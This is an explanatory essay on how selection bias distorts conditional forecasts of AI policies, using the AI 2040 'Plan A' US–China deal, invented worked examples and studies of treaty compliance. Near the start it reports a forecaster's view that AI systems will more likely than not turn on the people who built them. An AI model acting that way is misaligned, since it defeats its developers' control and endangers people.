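# Selection bias in conditional forecasts of AI strategies

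## Conditional forecasts and the effects of a strategy

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some event occurs, such as the adoption of a policy. Such forecasts are common in writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), which may give the chance of catastrophe if governments sign a treaty, if one company keeps its lead, or if development stops for a year. The probability depends partly on what the treaty or pause would do and partly on what kind of world would adopt it, but readers tend to take it as an estimate of the policy's effect alone. The second part can be larger than the first. It is usually called selection bias, which is the difference that would exist between adopting and non-adopting worlds even if the policy did nothing.

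*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, describes "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China to slow the approach to AI that far exceeds human ability. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the nonprofit's director and a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of total catastrophe at "something like 15%", conditional on doing Plan A. He gave this estimate in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* and added that different people have different answers.

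Earlier or later in most such conversations a second number turns up, and it does here. Kokotajlo also called it more likely than not, under current conditions, that AI systems will turn on the people who built them. It is tempting to subtract: more than 50% without the deal, 15% with it, so the deal must remove at least 35 points of risk. The two figures do not quite match, though. Total catastrophe may cover more than a revolt by AI systems, and "current conditions" is only one of the courses open to governments that do not sign. (The project has published estimates for the rival courses as well, which Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, tabulates, each on the assumption that the attempt starts in early 2029.)

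Even if someone fixed these problems, so that both figures concerned the same outcome and together covered every possible future, subtracting one from the other would still not give the effect of the deal. Two hypothetical forecasters could both put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Washington and Beijing sign, but disagree about what the deal does. The first believes that in the worlds where they sign, the risk would have been 45% if the talks had collapsed, so the deal removes 30 points. The second believes that two governments capable of signing such a deal would have managed the danger some other way, and that the risk in those worlds is 15% with or without it. A third forecaster, who thinks the deal slightly harmful and the signing worlds otherwise very safe, could also report 15%.

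### Conditioning and intervening

The conditional probability of an outcome Y given an event A has a short definition:

P(Y | A) = P(Y and A) / P(A)

A forecaster can compute the probability of Y given A by listing the courses the future might take, called worlds, and weighting each by its probability. The forecaster then removes every world in which A does not happen and finds the share of the remaining weight that belongs to worlds where Y happens. If A is the signing of a deal, the remaining worlds are the adopting worlds. This procedure removes worlds from the list without changing any of them.

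An intervention instead adds the deal from outside to every world on the list, including those where no government would have come close to making one. Everything else stays as it was when the deal arrived, including the leaders, the voters, and the AI systems with their flaws, and events continue from there. The interventional probability is the share of weight on worlds that then end in Y. It is written P(Y | do(A)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

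Governments sign deals under conditions that also affect the outcome, so the two probabilities differ. They would be equal if deals were signed at random. In *AI 2040*, the deal comes after a US election in which AI is the leading issue, and an electorate that worried would probably have pressed for stricter testing and tighter company rules even if China had refused to talk. Public alarm in that story is a confounder, a condition that affects both whether the strategy is adopted and how things turn out. It makes a deal more likely, and it also makes safety more likely through measures other than the deal.

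Two conditional forecasts can differ because of a confounder even when there is a plausible causal explanation. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight discusses a 2022 forecasting market on the war in Ukraine that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone and 5.4% if it did not. The obvious explanation is that NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. But perhaps nobody outside NATO knows how aggressive its leaders are. A declaration would then be evidence that they are aggressive, and aggressive leaders might also send tanks, which could lead to the launch. The market could give the same two percentages even if the no-fly zone itself were harmless. dynomight thinks the obvious explanation is probably correct here, which seems fair, but the percentages cannot establish it.

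Sometimes the outcome affects whether a policy is adopted. In another of dynomight's examples, a treaty to cut carbon dioxide emissions has no effect, but rising emissions frighten the public into demanding it. Emissions are then higher in the worlds with a treaty than in the worlds without one, so anyone who read the conditional forecasts causally would wrongly conclude that the treaty raises emissions.

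Setting the decision before the outcome helps with this second problem. Suppose one forecasts a company's share price two years from now, conditional on the board dismissing the chief executive next month. A later fall in the price cannot have caused the dismissal, but the two can still share a cause. dynomight imagines a new owner who hates the chief executive and also intends to ruin the company. Similarly, a catastrophe in 2035 cannot cause a deal in 2029, but evidence in 2028 that AI systems are slipping out of control could cause both the deal and, by another path, the catastrophe.

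### How a conditional question resolves

People have more reason to trust a forecast when they can check it afterwards, but they can check a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. In dynomight's treaty bet, one person stakes $9 that emissions will be up in ten years, and another stakes $1 that they will be down. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes the other's stake. If it doesn't, the bet is void and both get their money back.

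The refund is what makes the bet conditional. Write A for the treaty and Y for a rise in emissions. The expected gain, in dollars, for the person betting on a rise is

P(A) × [1 × P(Y | A) − 9 × (1 − P(Y | A))]

which is zero when P(Y | A) is exactly 90%. The chance of the treaty, P(A), multiplies the whole bracket. It alters how much money is likely to change hands but leaves the break-even point where it was. Without the refund that would no longer hold. If the person betting on a rise also lost the stake whenever the treaty failed, the fair odds would depend on the probability that a treaty passes and emissions rise together, and most of the betting might end up being about parliamentary votes.

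Forecasting questions that don't involve money follow the same rule: when the condition fails, nobody receives a score. An organiser can ask how likely catastrophe is if the deal is signed, and ask again for if it is not, but only one of the two questions will ever be scored. Kokotajlo put the authors' odds of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, so by their own estimate the 15% figure has at most a 20% chance of being tested.

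The voided question is a smaller loss than it looks, because even if both questions could be scored, the effect of the deal would remain unknown. Estimating that effect requires knowing what would have happened without a deal in the worlds where governments signed one. "What is the risk if there is no deal?" is about the worlds where governments did not sign, which may be quite different.

### Splitting the gap in two

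Statisticians express the missing quantity by assigning each world two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the deal and Y₀ without it. Each equals 1 for catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The effect of the deal in a given world is Y₁ − Y₀, which is −1 if the deal prevents a catastrophe, +1 if it causes one and 0 if it makes no difference. The world's inhabitants see only one of the two outcomes.

From here on, P(Y₁) and P(Y₀) stand for the chance of catastrophe with and without the deal. Taken over all worlds, P(Y₁) is the interventional probability P(Y | do(A)). In adopting worlds the outcome that people see is Y₁, so P(Y | A) is the same thing as P(Y₁ | A). In the other worlds they see Y₀. The difference between the two conditional forecasts is therefore

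P(Y | A) − P(Y | not A) = P(Y₁ | A) − P(Y₀ | not A)

Now subtract P(Y₀ | A) from the right-hand side and add it back. This is the baseline risk of the adopting worlds, the chance of catastrophe there had the deal not gone ahead. The total does not change, and the terms regroup:

P(Y | A) − P(Y | not A) = [P(Y₁ | A) − P(Y₀ | A)] + [P(Y₀ | A) − P(Y₀ | not A)]

The first bracket is the effect of the deal on adopting worlds, which is their risk with the deal minus their risk without it. The second is the selection bias, which is the difference in baseline risk between adopting and non-adopting worlds when neither has a deal. The risk in adopting worlds minus the risk in the others is the sum of the two.

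This decomposition is algebra, so it holds whatever makes governments sign. The difficult term is P(Y₀ | A), which appears in both brackets. It is the probability of the outcome, in worlds with a deal, had there been no deal. No forecasting question ever resolves on it, so a forecaster has to estimate it by argument.

### An example with alarmed and indifferent worlds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two kinds of world. In alarmed worlds, 30% of the total, governments and the public take the danger from AI seriously. In indifferent worlds, the other 70%, they mostly do not. Governments adopt an international pact in half of the alarmed worlds and in 5% of the indifferent ones. The risk of catastrophe in an alarmed world is 10% with the pact and 20% without it. In an indifferent world, it is 35% with the pact and 40% without it. The pact reduces the risk less there,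 perhaps because half-hearted governments enforce it badly.

A further assumption is that, within each kind of world, whether the pact goes through depends only on luck unrelated to the danger, such as a summit that happens to go well. An alarmed world without the pact then has the same underlying risk as an alarmed world with it, so the 20% applies to both.

This example counts outcomes across 4,000 hypothetical worlds because percentages of percentages are hard to follow. The table gives both potential outcomes for each group, including the ones nobody would observe.

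| Kind of world | Pact adopted? | Worlds | Catastrophes with the pact | Catastrophes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Yes | 600 | 60 | 120 |
| Indifferent | Yes | 140 | 49 | 56 |
| Alarmed | No | 600 | 60 | 120 |
| Indifferent | No | 2,660 | 931 | 1,064 |

A conditional forecast would compare how often catastrophe occurs in worlds with and without the pact. Governments adopt the pact in 740 worlds, and 60 + 49 = 109 of those end in catastrophe, or 14.7%. They do not adopt it in 3,260 worlds, and 120 + 1,064 = 1,184 of those end in catastrophe, or 36.3%. Catastrophe is therefore less than half as likely in worlds with the pact, a difference of 21.6 percentage points.

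The hidden term is the risk that the 740 adopting worlds would have faced without the pact. In that case, 120 + 56 = 176 of them would have ended in catastrophe, a baseline risk of 23.8%. The pact lowered their risk to 14.7%, so its effect on adopting worlds is a reduction of 9.1 percentage points. The other 12.5 points of the gap, more than half of the total, are due to selection, because even without the pact the adopting worlds would have had a lower risk than the 36.3% of the other worlds.

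Selection is this strong because alarmed worlds are much more common among worlds with a pact than among those without, and they start with half the risk of other worlds. They make up 30% of all worlds, but 81% of those with a pact (600 of 740) and 18% of those without (600 of 3,260).

In the interventional comparison, 1,100 of the 4,000 worlds (27.5%) end in catastrophe when the pact is imposed on all of them, and 1,360 (34%) when it is removed from all of them. The average effect over all worlds is therefore 6.5 points. This is smaller than the effect on adopting worlds because the pact works better in worlds where people are alarmed, and those worlds tend to adopt it. Mistaking the gap of 21.6 points for the average effect would overstate the benefit more than threefold. Of the 15.1 points of error, 12.5 come from the difference in baseline risk, and the other 2.6 arise because adoption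 is concentrated in the worlds where the pact works best.

The conditional forecasts would differ even if the pact had no effect. If the risk were 20% in every alarmed world and 40% in every indifferent one, with or without the pact, the forecasts would be 23.8% given adoption and 36.3% otherwise, and a forecaster would still be right to report a gap of 12.5 points. The forecast given adoption could be lower even if the pact did harm. If the pact raised the risk by 12 points in every world that adopted it, the forecast given adoption would be 35.8%, still slightly below the 36.3% without it.

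Better forecasters would not remove this bias, because the scoring rewards it. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for none. Suppose a forecaster answers the question "what is the risk if governments adopt the pact?" with the interventional figure, 27.5%. The question is scored only if governments adopt the pact, and in those cases a catastrophe occurs 14.7% of the time. The forecaster's average penalty is therefore about 0.016 higher than that of a rival who says 14.7%, so a well-calibrated forecaster learns to include the selection effect in the answer.

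Randomisation would remove the selection bias. If a coin toss decided on the pact in each world, alarmed worlds would be equally common with and without the pact, so the baseline risks would match and the second bracket of the decomposition would be zero. The forecasts would be 27.5% and 34%, and their difference would be the true average effect of 6.5 points. dynomight argues that conditional forecasts support causal conclusions when people know in advance that chance will settle the condition. However, the United States and China will not decide on a treaty at random.

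### Reading the 15% again

A forecaster who held the invented beliefs above would give a 14.7% chance of catastrophe conditional on the pact and an 18.5% chance that governments adopt it. Both figures are close to what Kokotajlo said on the podcast, but this isn't evidence that he holds similar beliefs, and his remarks about current conditions suggest a much higher baseline. A listener cannot infer the size of the pact's benefit from the 15% alone, because different beliefs can produce the same figure. Under the invented beliefs, the benefit was 9.1 points in the worlds that signed, but under others it could be 30 points or zero.

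It is also unclear which probability he was giving. "Conditional on doing Plan A" could mean the worlds in which governments come to the deal by themselves, or a world much like the present one with the deal put into it. The introduction to *AI 2040* suggests the second reading, since the AI Futures Project presents adoption of the plan as a recommendation and only the events that follow as predictions. Yet the scenario also includes a political history that leads up to the deal, and a forecaster who has that history in mind may well factor its alarmed voters and willing leaders into the estimate. In the invented example, the choice of reading changes the answer from 14.7% to 27.5%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the pact stay the same.

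It would have helped a lot if the interviewer had also asked how likely catastrophe is in futures where the two governments agree on a deal but it falls through the next morning for some trivial reason. An answer of 50% or more would mean that the deal itself provides most of the safety, while an answer of 20% would mean that most of the safety already existed when negotiations began.

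## What counts as attempting a strategy

Kokotajlo gave his 15% on the condition of "doing Plan A", but it is not obvious how much that involves. In a deal between governments, one side proposes terms, both leaders announce that they accept them, and officials adopt a binding text. Somebody then has to count chips and post inspectors, and both sides have to keep to the deal for years before anyone can call it successful. "If the strategy is attempted" could refer to any of these stages, and the forecast depends on which one is meant.

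A signed agreement can be suspended within three months. The United States and the United Kingdom signed a Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, covering £31 billion of investment in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It was suspended on 16 December over Britain's digital services tax, food standards and online safety rules (Fattahi 2025, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*). An investment agreement is weak evidence about a treaty to slow AI down. Still, this deal would have met the condition "if the two countries sign" in a forecasting question, but not a condition that required a working deal at the end of the year.

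### From proposal to success

In this example, the numbers are invented and the deal has no effect. Washington proposes it in 20,000 hypothetical worlds. Half are steady worlds, where governments trust each other somewhat and finish what they start, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The other half are fraught worlds, where the risk is 40%. The deal passes each later stage in 80% of the remaining steady worlds and 50% of the remaining fraught ones.

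| The deal is | Steady worlds left | Fraught worlds left | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 25.0% |
| Announced | 8,000 | 5,000 | 21.5% |
| Adopted | 6,400 | 2,500 | 18.4% |
| Carried out | 5,120 | 1,250 | 15.9% |
| Kept up | 4,096 | 625 | 14.0% |

The deal causes none of the 11-point fall in risk between the first row and the last. The risk falls because steady worlds make up half of the worlds where Washington proposes the deal and 87% of those where both sides keep it. The conditions that get a deal through each stage, such as competent officials or a working relationship between the two governments, also lower the risk in other ways.

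Success would come after the last row, and conditioning on it makes the problem worse. Most people would not call a deal successful if it ended in catastrophe, so the risk given success is close to zero by definition. This happens in arguments about pausing AI development. Critics warn that some parties could cheat, the work could move into military programmes, or progress could leap ahead when the pause ends. Supporters sometimes reply that those would be failed pauses and that a real one would prevent these problems. That may accurately describe what they want, but it doesn't show how often an attempt would produce it.

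Governments may propose or adopt a deal because something has frightened them, so the worlds that reach these early stages could be more dangerous than average. Once a deal exists, its survival depends more on competence and trust, so the later stages more often select for safer worlds, as in the table.

*AI 2040* assumes a good deal of success along the way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He also doubts the implementation. The project acknowledges that many of the necessary verification systems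 do not exist yet, but the scenario goes from prototypes to a near-complete count of the world's AI chips in about three years. A risk estimate that takes the scenario as given therefore assumes that this rollout succeeds.

### Intention to treat

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo and some of those given the drug don't finish the course. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, even if they took nothing. A per-protocol analysis leaves out patients who did not follow the instructions.

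Excluding patients who don't take their assigned drug can bias a trial's results, even though the drug cannot help them. The Coronary Drug Project was a large American trial in men who had survived a heart attack. Its investigators reported in 1980 that among men who took at least 80% of their doses of the drug clofibrate, about 15% died within five years, compared with about 25% of those who took less. The placebo group had a similar gap, with death rates of about 15% and 28%, so the difference cannot be credited to clofibrate. Because the placebo was inert, the men who kept taking it must have differed from the others in their health or habits.

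For a deal between governments, adopting the deal is like being assigned to treatment in a drug trial, and keeping the deal up is like taking the pills. The intention-to-treat forecast covers every world where governments adopt the deal, including those where it collapses in the second year. A government deciding whether to sign needs this forecast because it cannot guarantee that the deal will last.

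The comparison with medical trials is limited because governments don't adopt treaties at random. Counting the collapsed deals removes the selection that happens after adoption, but the worlds where governments adopt a treaty may still differ from the rest.

One can also legitimately ask the per-protocol question of how much risk would remain if both sides were made to keep the deal. Someone deciding how much to spend on inspectors might want to know. But the answer depends on what would happen if the fragile deals lasted too, and we can't estimate that from the deals that lasted unaided.

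### How often a deal might fail

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an international slowdown or pause deal dissolves or loses much of its effectiveness within five years. Lifland gives this estimate wide error bars and expects dissolution and impairment to contribute about equally. Friedman reports a ten-year figure of roughly 48% from the project's own analysis. The deal has to last about ten years in the scenario, where superintelligence arrives a decade after the deal begins.

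If both figures are right, a deal that survives its first five years has only a 13–20% chance of failing in the next five. If the yearly risk were constant, a 35–40% chance of failing within five years would become 58–64% within ten. Lifland suggests that one reason the risk might decline is that better AI systems could help develop technologies that make a deal more stable. But the same pattern would appear even if no deal ever became more stable, because the fragile ones would fail early, leaving those that were sturdy from the start.

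Past nuclear agreements have lasted for very different lengths of time. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023. The last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

To see what failure does to a forecast, take the 48% and add two invented risks: 10% if the deal holds and 30% if it fails. The risk for the attempt is

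0.52 × 10% + 0.48 × 30% = 5.2% + 14.4% = 19.6%

A forecaster who reports a 10% risk of catastrophe is counting only the deals that hold. The risk across all signed deals, including those that fail, is nearly twice as high. With these invented risks, each extra 10 percentage points in the chance of failure adds 2 points to the risk of catastrophe, so Lifland's five-year range would give 17–18%.

Kokotajlo's figures look odd under the same calculation. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems will more likely than not turn on their makers. If a failed deal returned the world to those conditions, and 48% of deals failed, the failures alone would contribute at least 24 percentage points of risk. That is more than the 15% he gave for the whole plan, even if the deals that hold carry no risk.

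His estimates could be consistent for several reasons. He may have had in mind a deal that holds, or he may expect a failure rate below 48%. Total catastrophe may be a narrower event than AI systems turning on their makers. Or he may think that even a failed deal leaves the world much safer than it is now, in which case the risk after failure would have to be below about 31% to fit his estimates.

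Lifland argues for that last possibility. If the deal dissolves three years into Plan A, AI systems will already have done a lot of useful work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on improving how governments make decisions. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that failure could instead leave the world worse off. The plan pauses progress in AI software while the physical infrastructure keeps growing. If the deal then fails, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, could run much faster than it would have without a deal. Both arguments seem plausible, but they imply opposite effects on the risk after failure.

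### Comparing deals that hold with deals that fail

It is tempting to take the invented 10% and 30% and conclude that keeping a deal alive removes 20 points of risk. That doesn't follow. The worlds where a deal holds may have been safer anyway, and the only way to tell is to ask about the baseline risk in each group, meaning the risk had governments never adopted the deal. Two hypothetical forecasters could agree on everything observable and give different baselines:

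| What would happen to the deal | Share of adopting worlds | Risk with the deal | Baseline, first forecaster | Baseline, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds | 52% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| It fails | 48% | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Average | | 19.6% | 24.6% | 19.8% |

The first forecaster believes that the deal removes 5 points whether or not it lasts, so the whole 20-point difference comes from the kind of world in which deals last. The second believes that a deal that holds removes 5 points and one that fails adds 5, perhaps for Forethought's reason. On that view, signing reduces the risk by only 0.2 points, even though the deals that hold cut it by a third.

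Randomising adoption would not remove this bias. If a coin toss had decided whether governments adopted the deal in the earlier example, which had no effect, the worlds with and without the deal would have the same mix of steady and fraught. The risk would be 18.4% in both groups, so comparing them would correctly show no effect. But if we then drop the worlds where governments adopted the deal and failed to carry it out or keep it up, the risk among the remaining worlds with the deal is 14.0%. The useless deal now appears to cut the risk by 4.4 points, because dropping worlds from only one group leaves the two groups with different mixes.

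This is why statisticians warn against conditioning on anything that happens after the treatment. The later event has other causes, and if some of them also affect the outcome, selecting on the event biases the comparison. The bias can go in either direction. Governments might abandon a strict deal because its inspectors keep finding violations, and stay in a weak one because it doesn't restrict them. The deals that last would then include many of the weakest, and a forecaster who looked only at lasting deals would underestimate the effect of a strict one.

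### Many policies under one name

The discussion so far has treated the deal as a single thing that either holds or fails. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has argued that causal questions go wrong when the treatment isn't that well defined. In a 2008 article with Sarah Taubman, he asked whether obesity shortens life. People can lose weight through exercise, dieting, surgery or smoking, and these have very different effects on how long they live. "The effect of losing weight" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the method. Judea Pearl later replied that obesity can have a well-defined effect even if nobody can change it directly. That reply helps less with a treaty, because somebody has to choose its provisions.

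"A pause" could refer to at least as many policies as "losing weight" could. It could stop the training of new models for six months or stop chip production for decades, and it could bind two countries or all of them. In the previous section's notation, Y₁ is the outcome in a given world with the deal. If "the deal" could be any of several policies, Y₁ has several possible values, and a forecaster who gives one number has averaged over them, weighting each by how likely governments are to choose that policy. Those weights vary between worlds, because a frightened government would probably choose a stricter policy than a relaxed one would. The forecast therefore mixes the effects of different policies as well as the risks of different worlds.

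Two people who give odds for Plan A may have different policies in mind, even though the plan is set out at great length. Semafor described it as a temporary pause of frontier AI research, but after an initial halt the plan would let AI reach the level of top human experts within about five years. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expects that most people who discuss the plan will never read it and will reduce it to a few sentences, starting with "We should slow down AI development".

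The full text leaves some choices open too. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's podcast interview, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and everyone could check what the others were doing. Much would depend on decisions that national regulators have yet to make, and a forecaster has to guess how good those would be.

### Plan A and Plan S

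An argument about whether Plan A is better than a longer halt, called Plan S, depends on the same guess. The version of Plan S that the scenario treats most sympathetically stops progress in AI capabilities for at least three to five years, then resumes it more slowly than Plan A would. Lifland prefers Plan A, mainly because any deal may fail and it makes sense to get useful research out of AI systems before that happens. He grants that the initial pause in Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that Plan A carries a higher risk of catastrophe from raising capabilities too fast. If deals rarely failed, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly ahead.

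His critics tend to argue from how governments work. Plan S needs one rule, which bans training new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Plan A needs regulators to make fine judgements about safety continuously for years, and one critic thinks the plan makes sense only if governance turns out surprisingly good.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, after which its model gets subtly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. The regulator opens talks with its Indian counterpart, but European and American companies have probably copied the method before the talks produce anything. The reader doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor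 of two, and proposed destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them, because governments are better at controlling physical objects. The project replied that this proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, though a secret AI programme might gain a larger advantage in a world with few chips.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also expects governments to do better than this. It answers the charge that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error by calling the plan "extremely iterative", with much more time for companies to gather evidence and for governments to respond reasonably. The critics doubt that governments would use the time well.

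Much of this could be a disagreement about competence, with little disagreement about what either plan would do in competent hands. Suppose both sides accept these invented risks of catastrophe:

| Governments are | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 10% | 14% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 25% |

Plan A is then better only if the chance of competent government is above about 79%. Someone who puts that chance at 90% gets 13% for Plan A and about 15% for Plan S. Someone who puts it at 50% gets 25% for Plan A and 19.5% for Plan S. These two people would recommend different plans even though they agree on every number in the table.

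Conditional forecasts could make Plan A look safer even for a government that would be safer with Plan S. Suppose Plan A is so complicated that 90% of the governments that adopt it are competent, compared with half of those that choose Plan S. The forecast risk would be 13% given Plan A and 19.5% given Plan S, so Plan A would look 6.5 points safer. But a government with an even chance of being competent would face a 25% risk under Plan A, 5.5 points more than under Plan S.

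## Strategies adopted where conditions already favour success

In the last example, competent governments were more likely to choose Plan A, and their competence lowered the risk under either plan. Political will, trust between rivals and a comfortable technical lead can work in the same way. This is favourable selection, in which the conditions that make a strategy possible also lower the baseline risk, so the conditional forecasts flatter the strategy. (Danger can also drive governments to act, which pushes the bias the other way.)

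### Worlds, actors and private information

Sometimes the favourable condition applies to the whole world, such as enough trust between the United States and China to sign an AI deal. Nobody can observe the two countries both with and without that trust in the same year, so a forecaster can rely only on past cases involving other rivals and other weapons.

In other cases the favourable condition is a trait of the actor that adopts the strategy. Some AI companies adopt a safety policy while their competitors do not, and all of them face the same public, the same regulators and roughly the same technology. We can compare the companies that adopt the policy with those that don't, but the adopters may be the ones that were already careful.

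The actor may also know something that the forecaster does not. For example, a company might promise never to release a model able to help someone build a biological weapon. If its engineers have tested the next two models and know that both fall well short of that ability, the company gives up nothing on those models by promising. An outsider who hears the promise is right to worry less about them, because the promise is evidence of what the tests found, even though it has not made the models any safer. Statisticians can adjust for a company's size or past record, which they can measure, but not for test results that the company keeps to itself.

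### Why high compliance proves little

Political scientists have argued about favourable selection for decades, because governments keep most of the treaties they sign. By the mid-1990s, one group had concluded from this record that treaties need little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and thought talking worked better than punishment.

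Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the compliance record but not the conclusion drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75% did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Finding equally few mistakes in both, she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise choose treaties they will have no trouble keeping.

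The important measure is therefore what Downs and colleagues call a treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. A government gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring it takes a stronger threat. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and if one breaks an agreed cut, the other returns to high tariffs for a time. In their worked example, threatening two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to abandon cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If governments dislike making such threats, most of the treaties they sign will be shallow, and they will comply with those treaties whether or not enforcement matters.

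Cold War arms treaties fit this account fairly well. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Both sides could comply while carrying out much of what they had already planned. Another cited example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, where most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

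They concede some exceptions. START, the treaty that Astral Codex Ten offered as an example of a durable deal, cut strategic warheads by 40% and had no provisions for enforcement. But the Soviet political system collapsed in the same years, which could explain both the treaty and the willingness to disarm. Estimating START's depth means guessing how many missiles the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, would have built without the treaty.

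Oil tankers provide better evidence of constraint. International limits on dumping oil at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks. These cost money and reduced cargo space, but almost all owners complied because ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. It is unlikely that owners complied because they had become more conscientious.

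### The dispute over Article VIII

Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides a good comparison group, which most treaties do not. A country that accepts the article promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. Members can wait for decades before accepting but cannot withdraw afterwards. So in any given year some members had accepted and others had not, and the IMF published information on which of them restricted payments.

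Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used these data for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354) and non-signatories in 76% (1,326 of 1,746). This raw gap of 50 points is equivalent to the difference between two conditional forecasts. Simmons then used a regression to compare countries with similar growth, trade conditions, use of IMF loans and recent history of restrictions. The estimated chance of restricting was 87% for a non-signatory and 69% for an otherwise identical signatory, so the gap shrank to 18 points. The effect was largest soon after a country had lifted its restrictions, at about 27 points, and had almost vanished six years after the last restriction.

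Simmons's explanation was reputation. Breaking a formal promise alarms investors, so a government that has made one tries harder to keep its payments open. But signing was an endogenous choice, and Simmons said in a footnote that she had not corrected for this, partly because there was no obvious instrument. An instrument is a variable that affects whether a country signs but has no other connection with its restrictions.

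von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the same governments would have kept payments open anyway. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most restrictions, and it generally didn't let them sign while restrictions were in place. Starting about four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After adjustment for economic conditions, their behaviour in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. Countries that would eventually sign also restricted less than those that never did, even long before signing.

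A regression can adjust for growth or trade, but nobody has a direct measure of a government's commitment to open markets. von Stein tried to allow for it with a selection model, which predicts signing and restricting together. In simplified form,

signing score = measured conditions + μ

restriction score = measured conditions + ε

A country signs the treaty if its first score is above zero, and restricts payments if its second score is above zero. μ and ε stand for the unmeasured influences on the first and second scores, respectively. A government that believes in open markets would have a high μ and a low ε. If that pattern is common, signatories restrict less partly because their ε is low, and an ordinary regression overstates the treaty's effect.

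The model estimates the correlation between μ and ε from the countries that behave unexpectedly. If a country signs when its measured conditions made signing unlikely, its μ is probably high. If such countries also restrict less than expected given their economies, the correlation must be negative. von Stein estimated it at −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the estimate for non-signatories was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

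With this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the uncorrected estimate, depending on how long ago the last restriction was. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens out governments that wouldn't comply, because qualifying takes enough effort to deter them. Investors can therefore use membership to identify serious governments, but membership itself does little to make those governments comply.

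In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. If governments face serious consequences for breaking a treaty, those that don't expect to comply will avoid joining it, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. Evidence that a treaty screens therefore cannot show that it doesn't constrain.

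Simmons and Hopkins also doubted that selection explained the drop in the estimate. They reran von Stein's model with both correlations set to zero, which removes the correction but keeps her other changes. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it. For those that had restricted the year before, it was 13.7 without and 9.8 with. The correction therefore accounted for about four points, and most of the rest of the drop came from other modelling decisions, especially how to account for the time since the last restriction. They also found that one variable identified signatories almost perfectly, a technical fault that meant the model's estimates would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

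They preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that didn't sign. They took 66 countries that signed in the fifth year of a six-year period and searched 1,634 other six-year periods for matches with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they added openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and democracy. They found matches for 42 to 47 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

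This is close to the original estimate, but it may not describe the typical signatory. About 66% of the matched signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, compared with a low of 31% among signatories in von Stein's data. Matching seems to have dropped many of the countries that had lifted their restrictions early, where the treaty could change the least.

Matching also assumes that the pairs do not differ in any important way that the researchers failed to measure. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) gives a cautionary example from an experiment on whether telephone calls raise voter turnout. Other researchers had matched people on the call list who were never called with similar people who were not on the list. Neither group received a call, but their turnout still differed by 5.6 points.

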